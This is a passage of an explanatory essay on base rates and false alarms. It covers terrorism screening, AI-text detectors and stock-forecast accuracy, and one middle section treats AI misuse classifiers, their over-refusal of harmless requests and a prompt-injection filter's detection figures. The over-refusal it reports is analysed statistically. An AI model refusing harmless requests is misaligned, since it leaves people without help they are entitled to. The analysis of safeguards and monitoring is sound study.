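*How to Not Catch Terrorists* (Schneier on Security, 2007) keeps the same error rates but assumes a billion possible plots a year, one of them real. That gives ten million false alarms per real plot, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The difference comes entirely from the assumptions about how many cases there are and how many are real. If the system judged people instead of events, and 1,000 of 300 million people were plotting, a 1% false-positive rate would mean three million innocent suspects, or about 3,000 per plotter. In all three estimates, a system with a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. They don't show that a much lower rate is impossible, because Schneier assumed the rate and didn't measure it.

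*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) gives reasons to expect that a low false-alarm rate will be hard to reach. A program that learns from examples needs many confirmed cases, and there are few confirmed terrorists. Their attacks also differ widely in motive and planning, so past cases are a poor guide to the next one. An agency could add people from its watch lists to the examples, but those lists include many innocent people, and the program would learn to repeat the mistakes. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) also warns that even well-managed searches for terrorists are likely to produce many false positives. Card fraud is much easier to screen for. Schneier cites an estimate that thieves misuse about 1% of US credit cards each year, which gives banks millions of examples, and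 a bank can resolve a false alarm with one phone call.

The computer scientist Ed Felten thought this kind of argument had some force but didn't settle the matter. In the Princeton CITP blog post *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, he imagined a program that scans a million messages, ten of them criminal, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Only 1% of its alarms are right. Felten argued that police could still be justified in listening to ten innocent conversations if the eleventh let them stop a serious crime. Agencies could also adjust the program to flag fewer messages, and test whether any setting was acceptable. He guessed that none would be, given the speech recognition of the time. One reader warned that false alarms could be miscounted, because investigators who believe a flagged person is guilty will tend to find evidence for it and then count a false alarm as a success.

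Police in Cardiff used face recognition at a football final in 2017. According to Scientific American, the software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as possible criminals, of whom 2,297 were false matches. The false-positive rate was therefore about 1.4%, and the predictive value was 7%. The software's sensitivity is unknown, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the cameras without being flagged.

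### Honest students and AI-text detectors

Cheating with AI, by contrast, may be common, so most alarms from software that detects AI-written essays may be right. But a university checks so many essays that even a low false-positive rate can lead it to accuse many honest students.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020. The research organization Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same products on 495 pre-2022 passages by well-known writers. To see what these results could mean for a university, suppose that 18,000 honest students each hand in ten essays a year.

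| Test | Detector | Human passages flagged | Honest essays flagged per year | Honest students flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | 0.11% | 200 | 200 |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.71% | 1,280 | 1,240 |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 3.8% | 6,900 | 5,800 |

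Even when a test produces no false alarms, the true rate could be above zero. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 1,992 passages is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, or about 270 honest essays flagged a year. For 495 passages, the limit is about 1,090 essays a year. This second limit should be higher, because Epoch AI took five passages from each writer, and passages by the same person aren't independent.

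Neither test included student essays. Half of Jabarian and Imas's passages came from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, reviews and CVs. The type of writing matters a good deal, since 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms in the Epoch AI test were for fiction. A university that wants to know how often a detector will wrongly flag its students' work should test it on essays they wrote before AI tools existed.

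The last column of the table also assumes that a detector's mistakes are random. If the detector instead reacts to some students' normal style, it will flag the same people repeatedly. In the extreme case, GPTZero's false positive rate of 0.71% would mean that about 130 honest students had all ten essays flagged. They would look like the worst cheats in the university, and testing another essay with the same detector wouldn't help them.

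If another 2,000 students handed in only AI-written essays, and GPTZero detected 98% of these, in line with Jabarian and Imas's results, about 94% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written. That is far better than the polygraph. A flag would be a good reason to ask a student about an essay, but not enough to expel someone. Over the year, the detector would flag practically all the cheats at least once, but also the 1,240 honest students in the table. If a university expelled everyone with a flagged essay, about 38% of those expelled would be innocent.

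Cheats can also adapt more easily than honest students can. In the Epoch AI test, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text written from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the AI imitated a particular author. A student may also have used AI only to correct an essay's grammar, which some universities allow. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false-positive rate it can accept, then adjust the detector to stay below it. They call 0.5% a strict limit, but it would still allow 900 false alarms a year at this university.

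### Filters for misuse of AI models

AI companies use classifiers to detect requests for dangerous help, such as with making weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such system led its models to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In a month of real use, a newer system refused 0.05%.

If a service received 100 million harmless requests a day, these rates would mean 380,000 and 50,000 wrong refusals daily. The base rate of misuse is unknown. If one request in a million were dangerous, there would be about 100 a day, so even if the newer system caught them all, it would refuse about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

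An average rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first system, reports that the filter flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test but 26% of those in a test written for experts. A chemist who asked ten questions like those in the expert test could expect two or three refusals, while most other users would rarely notice the filter. Larger classifiers gave fewer of these false alarms and were no easier to get around.

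Some flagged requests go to another model instead of being refused. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when the filter flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have their own filters, and according to an Anthropic help page, these models may pass cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. These filters also check files and search results that the model reads, so text the user didn't write can set them off.

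When an alarm is false, passing the request to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it. Someone who asks about a blood test, for example, gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. It therefore makes sense to flag requests at a lower probability of danger than if flagged requests were refused.

### When a weak alarm is still useful

Anthropic applied this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which was close to a constant "yes" within biology. The company knew that most of the people affected would have harmless questions, but thought that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocking nearly everything is better than using the available classifier or blocking nothing if a miss is bad enough and the classifier isn't good enough. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a better classifier, and the number of biology requests that went to the weaker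 model fell by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there, so professional biologists still face much of the inconvenience.

Even when an attack would be catastrophic, the benefit of blocking a dangerous request depends on how much harder that makes the attack, just as the benefit of finding a cancer depends on whether treatment helps. If the person could get the same answer from a library, blocking the request achieves little and may not justify the false alarms. Anthropic's case depends on its finding that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

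A weak alarm is also useful if a second check takes little extra work. In Anthropic's newer system, a quick check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and a more powerful classifier examines only those that look suspicious. Suppose the quick check flags 5% of 100 million harmless requests a day, and the second classifier refuses 1% of those flagged. The first stage raises five million false alarms a day, but users see only 50,000 refusals. Anthropic says that the newer system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the old one.

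The weakness of staged review is that the second stage can't catch what the first one missed. If the first stage catches 98% of dangerous requests and the second catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about 93%. The first stage therefore needs high sensitivity, even if it raises many false alarms. The second must be able to rule those out, which it can't do if it makes the same mistakes.

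Waiting can also serve as a second check. Acting on every intrusion alarm is too expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies under which a company waits before it responds. This works if the intruder will probably give further signs, unless all the damage can be done in a minute.

Staged review takes a lot of labour when the second stage is a person, and the usual error rates don't measure that labour. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that looks for malicious instructions in the material that AI systems read. The filter can allow an item, block it or refer it to a human reviewer. If a referral counts as an alarm, the filter has a sensitivity of 94.8% and a false-positive rate of 11.7%. If only a block counts, the sensitivity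 in the same run is 0.8% and the false-positive rate is 1.5%. The filter left almost all of the detection to the reviewer and referred 68.5% of all items.

That share is so high partly because most of the test items were attacks. But the two false-positive rates imply that about 10% of harmless items also went to the reviewer. At that rate, if there were 100 million harmless requests a day, people would have to read 10 million of them.

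### When reviewers stop listening

The calculations so far assume that someone investigates every alarm properly, which Axelsson doubted. He assumed that his security officer would tolerate half of the alarms being false, and thought even this was generous. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most operators would lose all faith in a device with that rate of false alarms. He believed that the officer would learn to ignore alarms if their predictive value was low, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

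The evidence for this is indirect. Axelsson found no experiments on people who monitor computers for intrusions. People still leave buildings when they hear a fire alarm, although most fire alarms are false. How soon reviewers give up probably depends on how often the alarms are wrong, how much work each one causes, and how bad a miss would be.

Still, ignoring even some of the alarms can change which detector is better. Suppose one detector catches both of the day's intrusions at Axelsson's site but also raises 100 false alarms, and the officer investigates only one alarm in ten. He will find one intrusion every five days on average. Another detector catches only 70% of intrusions but raises one false alarm a day, so he investigates every alarm. He will find an average of seven intrusions in five days.

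## Predicting whether stocks will rise: accuracy against the base rate

Tornadoes, cancers and spies are rare, so the rule to beat in the earlier examples was always predicting "no". Share prices rise more often than they fall, so a stock market forecaster has to beat always predicting a rise, which takes no skill and is right more than half the time. Yet people often compare a forecaster's hit rate, the percentage of predictions of a rise or fall that are right, with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Hit rate is another name for accuracy, and it misleads here in the same way as in the earlier examples.

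### How often the market rises

The S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large US companies, rose on 53.7% of days from 1951 to 2024, according to Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025). Gains are more common over longer periods because the small upward drift adds up while the daily ups and downs partly cancel. Alpha Architect's *Pitfalls When Assessing Market Timing Strategies* (2019) reports that the US market rose in 62% of months from 1960 to 2018. A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Ups and the Downs of the Stock Market* (2026) counts gains in 73 of 99 years, or 74%, provided that 2026 ends with a gain. Someone who always predicts "up" will therefore be right about 54% of the time for days and 74% for years.

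These are long-run averages. In 2019, 59.7% of days were up days, but in 2022 only 43.0% were. Someone who predicted "down" every day in 2022 would have been right 57% of the time, with no more skill than it took to predict "up" every day in 2019. A fair test therefore compares a forecaster's accuracy with the base rate for the days they forecast.

Comparing a forecaster with a coin toss can overstate the forecaster's skill. Alpha Architect gives an example involving a trading rule based on monthly changes in consumer prices. Consumer prices rose in 88% of months, so the rule nearly always signals "buy". A rule that signaled "buy" in 88% of months, picked at random, would be right in 62% of those months and 38% of the others, for an overall hit rate of 59%. Compared with a coin toss, this random rule would seem to have nine percentage points of skill, although it uses no information.

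A pattern in past prices can mislead in the same way. RBC Wealth Management's *S&P 500 Stats... A Lot of “Bull”* presents it as encouraging that the year after a gain was also positive 75% of the time. But about 74% of all years are positive, so a gain last year is almost no help in predicting whether this year will be positive.

### Merton's model and the stopped clock

The economist Robert Merton proposed a better yardstick. Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I*, considered a forecaster who says only whether stocks will do better than safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and not by how much. Two numbers describe this forecaster:

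- p1 is the chance of a correct call when stocks do worse than safe assets.
- p2 is the chance of a correct call when stocks do better.

Merton showed that the forecasts are worthless if p1 + p2 = 1 and valuable if the sum is greater than 1. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, an "up" call multiplies the odds that stocks will do better by p2 / (1 − p1). If p1 + p2 = 1, this ratio is 1, so the call leaves the odds unchanged and is worth nothing to an investor.

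If the sum is less than 1, an investor who notices can profit by doing the opposite of what the forecasts suggest, as with the always-wrong weather service. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, doubt that such forecasters exist, because anyone skilled enough to be so reliably wrong would surely notice that they were.

Suppose stocks beat safe assets on 54% of days, and a forecaster has a p1 of 0.52 and a p2 of 0.55. Over 10,000 days, the forecasts would be distributed as follows.

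| | Stocks do better | Stocks do worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "up" | 2,970 | 2,208 | 5,178 |
| Forecast "down" | 2,430 | 2,392 | 4,822 |
| Total | 5,400 | 4,600 | 10,000 |

The forecaster is right 5,362 times, a hit rate of 53.6%, while saying "up" every day would give 54%. But p1 + p2 is 1.07, which is above 1, so the calls do carry information. The chance that stocks do better is 57.4% after an "up" call and 50.4% after a "down" call.

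The information is of limited use, though, because stocks are slightly more likely to rise than fall even after a "down" call. An investor who would leave the market only if the chance of a rise fell below 50% can ignore this forecaster. An investor who would leave at anything below 55%, or who can hold somewhat more stock after "up" calls and less after "down" calls, can benefit.

The hit rate alone doesn't show whether a forecaster knows anything, and even a hit rate above one half doesn't guarantee that the forecasts have value. Henriksson and Merton compare someone who always says "up" to a stopped clock. That forecaster is right whenever stocks rise (p2 = 1) and wrong whenever they don't (p1 = 0). Because p1 and p2 sum to exactly 1, the forecasts are worthless, however high the hit rate.

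A high hit rate isn't necessary either. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 90% of bad years but only 30% of good ones. If 74% of years are good, the hit rate is 0.74 × 30% + 0.26 × 90%, or about 46%, which is worse than a coin toss. But p1 + p2 is 1.2, and when this forecaster says "up", the chance of a good year rises from 74% to about 90%.

If the event is "stocks do better", p2 is the forecaster's sensitivity and p1 is the specificity. Subtracting the false-positive rate, 1 − p1, from p2 gives p1 + p2 − 1, which is the Peirce score from the argument over Finley's tornadoes. Granger and Pesaran (1999), in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, linked the tests used in finance to this score, which meteorologists knew as the Kuipers score. They complained that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned the decision theory that weather forecasters still used.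 The forecaster in the table has a Peirce score of 0.07, compared with 0.52 for Finley.

Henriksson and Merton also interpret the score in terms of money. A put option is insurance that pays out when the market does worse than an agreed level. Suppose an investor puts everything into stocks after an "up" call and everything into safe assets after a "down" call. On average, this gives the same results as keeping a share p2 of the money in stocks and the rest in safe assets, plus free put options covering a share p1 + p2 − 1. For the forecaster in the table, that is 55 cents of each dollar in stocks and free insurance on 7 cents. For a perfect forecaster, the whole dollar is in stocks and fully insured for free.

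### Testing a forecaster's record

Nobody can observe p1 and p2, so investors estimate them from a record of past calls, and luck may strongly affect a short record. Henriksson and Merton worked out how to account for that luck. Suppose that over 12 months stocks did better in eight and worse in four. A forecaster said "down" four times and was right three of those times, so 10 of the 12 calls were right.

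The months are like 12 cards, four of them marked "down". Someone without skill who predicts "down" four times is in effect drawing four cards at random. There are 495 possible sets of four cards, and 33 of them contain at least three marked cards, so the chance of doing this well by luck is 6.7%. Comparing the record with coin tosses would overstate the evidence of skill, because the chance of at least 10 heads in 12 tosses is only 1.9%.

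The method doesn't require knowing p1 or p2 beforehand or assuming anything about how stock prices behave. It uses only the number of good and bad months and the number of "down" calls. Someone who never says "down" can't pass, because there are no "down" calls to test. But a test against a coin would give overwhelming evidence of skill for someone who said "up" every month from 1960 to 2018, since a coin would match that hit rate less than once in a billion tries. Henriksson and Merton say that the coin test is appropriate only if there is strong reason to think the forecaster is equally good at calling both kinds of market.

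It takes a long time to distinguish a small amount of skill from luck. Over a year of 250 trading days, a forecaster with no skill would score 0.07 or higher about 13% of the time. Henriksson and Merton's tables use a stricter standard, which a forecaster with no skill would meet only 1% of the time. A forecaster whose true score is 0.07 would need more than ten years of daily forecasts to have a 90% chance of meeting it.

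Fund managers often keep their forecasts private, leaving only the fund's returns to study. Henriksson and Merton's second test checks whether the fund follows the market more closely when stocks do better than safe assets than when they do worse, as it should if the manager can tell the two apart. This test needs assumptions about how the market prices shares. They mention a 1966 study by Treynor and Mazuy that looked for a similar pattern in the yearly returns of 57 funds and found convincing signs of timing skill in only one. Luck alone could easily produce one such fund in 57, but with so few yearly returns, the study could also have missed modest skill in many of the others.

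### How accurate a market timer has to be

A market timer moves money out of stocks when they look likely to do badly and back in when they look likely to do well. The natural alternative is to buy stocks and hold them, and a score above zero isn't enough to beat it. The 7-cent insurance above is worth having, but the investor who gets it has only 55 cents of each dollar in stocks and gives up part of the market's usual gain on the rest.

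If every rise and fall were the same size and safe assets paid nothing, missing a rise would cost as much as avoiding a fall would save. The more accurate forecaster would then earn more, so a market timer would beat a constant forecast of "up" only by being right more often. Before trading costs, that means being right more than about 74% of the time for yearly forecasts and 54% for daily ones. Real moves differ in size, so the true thresholds will be somewhat different.

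In 1975 William Sharpe, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, estimated how often a market timer must be right to gain from switching yearly between US stocks and safe assets. Buzzacchi and Ghezzi (2021) report his conclusion as at least 7 years out of 10. ETF Trends, like much of the trade press, says a timer must be right 74% of the time to beat a passive portfolio "at a comparable level of risk". That condition matters because a timer who spends some years out of stocks takes less risk than someone who always holds them. Buzzacchi and Ghezzi repeated the study with newer data and a better estimate of commissions. These changes made timing look somewhat more promising in hindsight, but Buzzacchi and Ghezzi still supported Sharpe's conclusion.

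A single hit rate does not show whether the correct calls came in bull (rising) or bear (falling) markets. Chua, Woodward and To (1987), in *Potential Gains from Stock Market Timing in Canada*, simulated investors who switched between Canadian stocks and government bills with different accuracies in the two kinds of market. They concluded that successful timing took at least 80% accuracy in both, which is probably beyond most managers. Antoons (2018), in *Market Timing*, describes an earlier study by Chua and Woodward that used US data from 1926 to 1983. The second-to-last column in the table is calculated from the two accuracies.

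| Market | Bull markets called correctly | Bear markets called correctly | p1 + p2 − 1 | Compared with buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | Timing pays |
| US | 70% | 80% | 0.50 | Timing pays |
| US | 60% | 90% | 0.50 | Timing pays |
| US | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | Timing loses |
| Canada | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | Minimum for timing to pay |

The fourth forecaster never misses a bear market but still does worse than someone who holds stocks throughout. The first does better than that investor despite a lower score. The score weights p1 (accuracy in bear markets) and p2 (accuracy in bull markets) equally, but for someone who moves all their money in and out of a market that mostly rises, a point of p2 is worth more. Chua and colleagues describe buying and holding as 100% accuracy in bull markets and zero in bear markets. A market timer therefore gives up some accuracy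 in bull markets, where it matters more, to gain some in bear markets.

Public forecasters don't seem to come close to these requirements. Antoons cites a website's record of 6,582 forecasts of the US market by 68 experts. Forty-two of the experts were right less than half the time, and the best was right 68.2% of the time. Antoons concludes that none of them could have made money after costs, but hit rates alone can't establish that, because a forecaster with a low hit rate can still be useful, as the gloomy one above would be. The 68.2% doesn't prove that the best expert had skill, either. The experts averaged about 97 forecasts each, and if 68 people each guessed 97 coin tosses, the luckiest would typically get about 62% right. Someone who leaned towards "up" in a rising market could do better.

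Clarke, FitzGerald and two colleagues (1989) thought that Sharpe's argument had made people too pessimistic. In *Market Timing with Imperfect Information*, they calculate that a timer who follows optimal rules can expect higher returns and lower risk than someone who buys and holds. They estimate, for example, that a model whose forecasts account for 9% of the variation in monthly returns (an R-squared of 0.09) would earn an extra 5.9% a year. If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves, such a model can tell better-than-average months from worse-than-average ones only about 60% of the time, well short of 80%.

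Part of the reason 60% accuracy can be enough is that an optimal rule doesn't treat all forecasts alike. Suppose all moves are the same size, and a model sorts months into four equally common kinds, in which the chance of a rise is 76%, 68%, 56% and 48%. The average is 62%, the usual monthly base rate, so a buy-and-hold investor is right 62% of the time. A timer who leaves the market whenever the chance is below average sits out the last two kinds and is right 60% of the time, which is worse than buying and holding. Another timer, using the same model, leaves only when the chance is below 50%. This timer is right 63% of the time and does slightly better than buying and holding. If the model never gave a chance below 50%, the second timer would never sell and would do exactly as well as a buy-and-hold investor.

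Chua and colleagues assume a timer with a fixed accuracy in each kind of market who acts on every call, including calls that a sensible investor would ignore. Clarke and colleagues assume that the timer knows how far to trust each forecast and that the model keeps working. A timer who overestimates the model will leave the market too often and can end up behind. The two results are therefore compatible. It remains an open question whether anyone can predict 9% of the variation in future monthly returns. That share is small, but it is hard to achieve when other investors are looking for the same patterns.

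The required accuracy also depends heavily on the period. Bauer and Dahlquist (2001), in *Market Timing and Roulette Wheels*, examined every possible sequence of quarterly choices between large US stocks and government bills from 1995 to 1999. Two choices in each of 20 quarters give just over a million sequences, and buying and holding stocks beat about 99.8% of them. But in 1994, about 591 out of 1,000 managers who chose at random each month would have beaten buying and holding. If 650 of the 1,000 had done so, luck would account for most of them, and Bauer and Dahlquist ask whether all 650 should have earned a bonus.

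### Same-day predictions for an index fund

SPY is a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, tested several programs on the fund's daily prices. Each morning, a program received the day's opening price and the previous two days' opening and closing prices, then predicted whether the fund would close above or below the previous day's close. The test covered the last 800 trading days up to March 2024, and before each prediction the programs learned only from earlier days. This is sensible because training on later prices can make a program look far better than it would be in use.

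Always predicting "up" was right on 52.6% of the test days. This base rate was low partly because the test days included 2022. Three of the programs, LightGBM, XGBoost and random forest, combine many decision trees, which are chains of simple yes-or-no questions about the data. Chen gives enough figures to calculate p1 and p2 for these three.

| Predictor | Hit rate | Rises called correctly (p2) | Falls called correctly (p1) | p1 + p2 − 1 |
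|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 52.6% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| LightGBM | 52.8% | 25.0% | 83.6% | 0.09 |
| XGBoost | 58.4% | 43.3% | 75.2% | 0.19 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 52.1% | 71.2% | 0.23 |

LightGBM made 422 correct predictions, only two more than the constant rule's 420. But it predicted "down" on four days out of five, and its predictions separated rises from falls well enough to pass Henriksson and Merton's test comfortably. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, had the best hit rate, 71.1%.

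The programs had an easier task than market timers, so their results are less remarkable than they look beside the accuracies in the debate over market timing. By the time the market opens, part of the change since the previous close has already happened. If the fund opens 1% higher, it will probably close higher too, and a program can learn this without being able to predict anything about the rest of the day. Suppose overnight moves account for about 38% of the variance of daily price changes, and the rest is chance. Someone who always guessed that the fund would close higher when it opened higher, and lower when it opened lower, would then be right 71% of the time.

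That guess would have been a better baseline than "up", but Chen didn't include it, so the study is weak evidence that the programs can predict what happens after the opening. An investor who buys at the opening price doesn't get the overnight rise. If the fund opens 1% up and closes 0.4% up, the prediction of a rise was correct, but the investor has lost about 0.6%. Chen warns that the forecasts aren't equivalent to ones made before the market opens, and doesn't claim that anyone could profit from them.

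Chen also measured how often XGBoost was right when it predicted a larger move.

| Size of predicted move | Days | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 799 | 58.4% |
| At least 0.5% | 420 | 61.9% |
| At least 1% | 154 | 72.7% |
| At least 1.5% | 54 | 79.6% |
| At least 2% | 20 | 90.0% |
| At least 3% | 5 | 100% |

A forecaster could plausibly be right more often when it predicts a large move, and an investor could choose to act only on those days. But the opening price had the most influence on XGBoost's predictions, so many of its predictions of large moves probably came on days when the price had already jumped overnight. Chen also doesn't give the share of these days on which the fund rose, so the table doesn't show how well a constant rule would have done on them. The perfect score in the last row covers only five predictions, and a forecaster who is right 55% of the time will get all five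 right about once in 20 tries.

SPY was a favourable choice of fund. When Chen ran XGBoost on 541 US stocks and funds and ranked them by how accurate its predictions were across different sizes of predicted move, SPY came fourth. The results also varied between periods. In a separate test on the bull market of 2013 to 2019, XGBoost's hit rate was 55.6%. Crestmont Research counts 54.9% of days in the 2010s as up days, and 59.7% in 2019, so XGBoost may have done no better in that test than always predicting a rise.

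## Why a trader who is usually right can lose money

A hit rate counts every correct call equally, but a trader's profit depends on how far the price moves each time and on trading costs. Suppose a trader is right on ten days when the market moves 0.2% and wrong on one day when it moves 5%. The hit rate is 91%, but the trader has lost about 3% before costs.

### The break-even hit rate

Three numbers decide how often a trader has to be right. Write W for the average gain on a correct call, L for the average loss on a wrong one, and *k* for the cost of a trade, such as the broker's fee. With a hit rate of *h*,

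average profit per trade = *h* × W − (1 − *h*) × L − *k*.

Setting this to zero gives

break-even hit rate = (L + *k*) / (W + L).

If trading is free, this is the fruit grower's threshold for spraying against frost, with W in place of B and L in place of C. The first formula can also be written as

average profit per trade = (W + L) × (hit rate − break-even hit rate).

If gains and losses are both 1% and each trade costs 0.1%, a trader must be right 55% of the time (1.1 / 2) to break even. Someone who always predicts that the market will rise tomorrow is right about 54% of the time, and a trader who is right 54% of the time loses an average of 0.02% per trade.

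Trading costs matter more when price moves are small. With gains and losses of 0.2%, the same 0.1% cost raises the break-even hit rate to 75%. With gains and losses of 5%, the break-even rate is only 51%. Someone who buys once and holds pays the cost once, which gives "always up" another advantage over a forecaster who keeps changing position.

A trader whose gains are twice as large as the losses needs to be right only a third of the time to break even before trading costs. With gains of 2%, losses of 1% and a hit rate of 40%, the trader makes an average of 0.2% a trade, even though most of the calls are wrong.

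Traders can also get a high hit rate without any skill by choosing when to sell. Suppose a price is equally likely to take a small step up or down at any moment, and a trader sells after either gaining 1% or losing 9%. On average, the trader will win nine times out of ten, but the nine gains of 1% will cancel the one loss of 9%. A trader who instead sells after gaining 9% or losing 1% will win one time in ten. On average, both traders break even before trading costs and lose money after them.

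### Ninety-nine small wins and one large loss

Suppose a trader wins $1 on 99% of trades and loses $120 on each of the rest. The average result is $0.99 − $1.20, a loss of 21 cents a trade. To break even, the trader would have to win 120 of every 121 trades, or about 99.2%.

Selling put options can be a way of selling insurance against market crashes. The seller collects a small premium and keeps it in most months, but pays out many times the premium in a crash. This can be a sound business if the premium is high enough. A seller who collected $1.30 instead of $1, with the same 99% hit rate and the same losses, would make about 9 cents a trade.

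A long record of success doesn't distinguish them either. If each makes one trade a month, each has a 30% chance of going ten years without a loss. By the rule of three, 120 wins in a row show only that the chance of a loss is probably below 2.5% per trade. The seller who collects $1 needs it to be below 0.83%, and showing that would take about 360 wins in a row, or 30 years.

Even after 30 years of wins, a trader could not tell from the record how large the first loss will be, because the record up to that day would be the same if the loss were $500 instead of $120.

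### Being right and being exposed

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, distinguishes between being right about whether something will happen and having money at stake on how large it will be. He has described telling colleagues that the market had about a 70% chance of rising over the next week, while he was betting heavily on a fall. He did so because he expected any rise to be small and any fall to be large. If a rise would be 1% and a fall 10%, the average change is 0.7 × 1% − 0.3 × 10%, or −2.3%. Taleb's bet would lose 70% of the time but make money on average.

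Taleb concludes that success at yes-or-no forecasts is a poor guide to success in markets, where gains and losses vary so much in size. But a set of yes-or-no forecasts can describe size too. A forecaster could give the chance that the market will fall by at least 1%, by at least 2%, and so on. If falls come in whole percentage points, adding up these chances gives the average loss from falls. In Taleb's example, the first ten chances are 30% each and the rest are zero, so they add up to 3 percentage points, the same as 0.3 × 10%. Some bets also have a fixed payoff, such as $1 if a candidate wins an election, so only the probability matters.

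This defence is weakest for very large losses. A forecaster may put the chance of the market halving this year at 0.1%, but a few decades of data can't show whether the true chance is 0.1% or 1%. Someone who sells crash insurance could make money if it is 0.1% and lose money if it is 1%.

### Evidence in favour of direction accuracy

Direction accuracy can still be better than the measures economists usually use, which record how far a forecast was from the actual figure. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms buy professional forecasts when, by these measures, a naive model would often do about as well. They found only very weak relationships between these measures and the profits from using the forecasts.

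Dorfman and McIntosh (1997) report in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* that Leitch and Tanner studied forecasts of interest rates on short-term US government debt, and that larger errors often went with larger profits. Accuracy in predicting direction, however, was significantly correlated with profit, and Leitch and Tanner suggested that it might be a better sign of a good forecast.

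A trader can lose money by following the more accurate of two forecasts. Suppose a price is 100 today and 101 tomorrow. A forecast of 104 is wrong by 3, and a forecast of 99.5 is wrong by only 1.5. But a trader who believes the first forecast buys and makes money, while one who believes the second sells and loses money.

Dorfman and McIntosh then estimated how much different levels of accuracy are worth. They simulated a year of daily trading in a contract for 5,000 bushels of corn or soybeans, using actual prices from 1988. For each level of accuracy, they randomly distributed the right and wrong calls over 250 days, and repeated this 5,000 times. The table gives the value of a year's trading to someone who cares little about risk.

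| Direction accuracy | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,200 | −$6,300 |
| 55% | −$1,700 | $6,400 |
| 60% | $2,500 | $18,800 |
| 70% | $11,100 | $44,500 |
| 80% | $19,700 | $69,400 |

A forecaster who is right 55% of the time loses money on corn and makes money on soybeans. Judging from the simulation's results, a contract's value moved by about $170 a day for corn and $510 for soybeans. Changing position cost $50, and someone guessing at random would do so about every second day, at an average cost of $25 a day. With these figures, the break-even formula gives hit rates of about 57% for corn and 52% for soybeans, which fit the table.

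The simulation can't show that real forecasters with higher accuracy earn more. Dorfman and McIntosh placed the correct calls at random, so their simulated forecaster was as likely to be right on days with large price moves as on days with small ones. They point out that in practice, *when* a forecaster is right can matter more than how often. Leitch and Tanner's result is better evidence because it comes from real forecasts, though only of interest rates. Their result is a good reason to prefer direction accuracy to the usual error measures when profit figures aren't available. When they are, Dorfman and McIntosh recommend using profit, adjusted for the trader's attitude to risk.

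### A 60% hit rate and a mistaken loss

Some recent machine-learning papers report both a hit rate and a trading result, and the two can seem hard to reconcile. Weinberg (2025), in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction*, reports an accuracy of 60.14% on 286 daily predictions. Weinberg then calculates that someone who traded on them every day would lose money:

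0.6014 × 0.04% − 0.3986 × 0.04% − 0.02% = −0.012% a day.

The 0.02% is the trading cost, and the 0.04% is the index's average daily return. That return is small because rises and falls mostly cancel out. The formula uses the average size of a move, whether up or down, which is much larger.

A rough figure is available from Bohra and Vijay (2026), in *WaVeFuse*, another study of stock-index forecasts. They give a volatility of 13.6% a year for an index of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, in a test that ended in December 2023, as Weinberg's did. If daily returns follow a bell curve, this means an average move of about 0.7% a day. The corrected sum is

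0.6014 × 0.7% − 0.3986 × 0.7% − 0.02% = 0.12% a day.

The loss becomes a gain of about 30% a year before compounding, assuming the predictions are as accurate for large moves as for small ones. The break-even hit rate falls from 75% to about 51%. The result would be positive for any average move above 0.1%. Weinberg uses the negative figure to argue, correctly, that direction accuracy doesn't guarantee a profit, but the calculation doesn't show this.

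Such a large gain from public price data is a reason to check the 60.14% more closely. Weinberg trained 35 models, five kinds on each of seven price series, and combined the predictions of the best seven by vote. The 35 models had an average accuracy of 50.4% and ranged from 44% to 57%. Coin tosses would give similar results. If 35 people each guessed 286 times by tossing a coin, the best would typically be right about 56% of the time and the worst about 44%.

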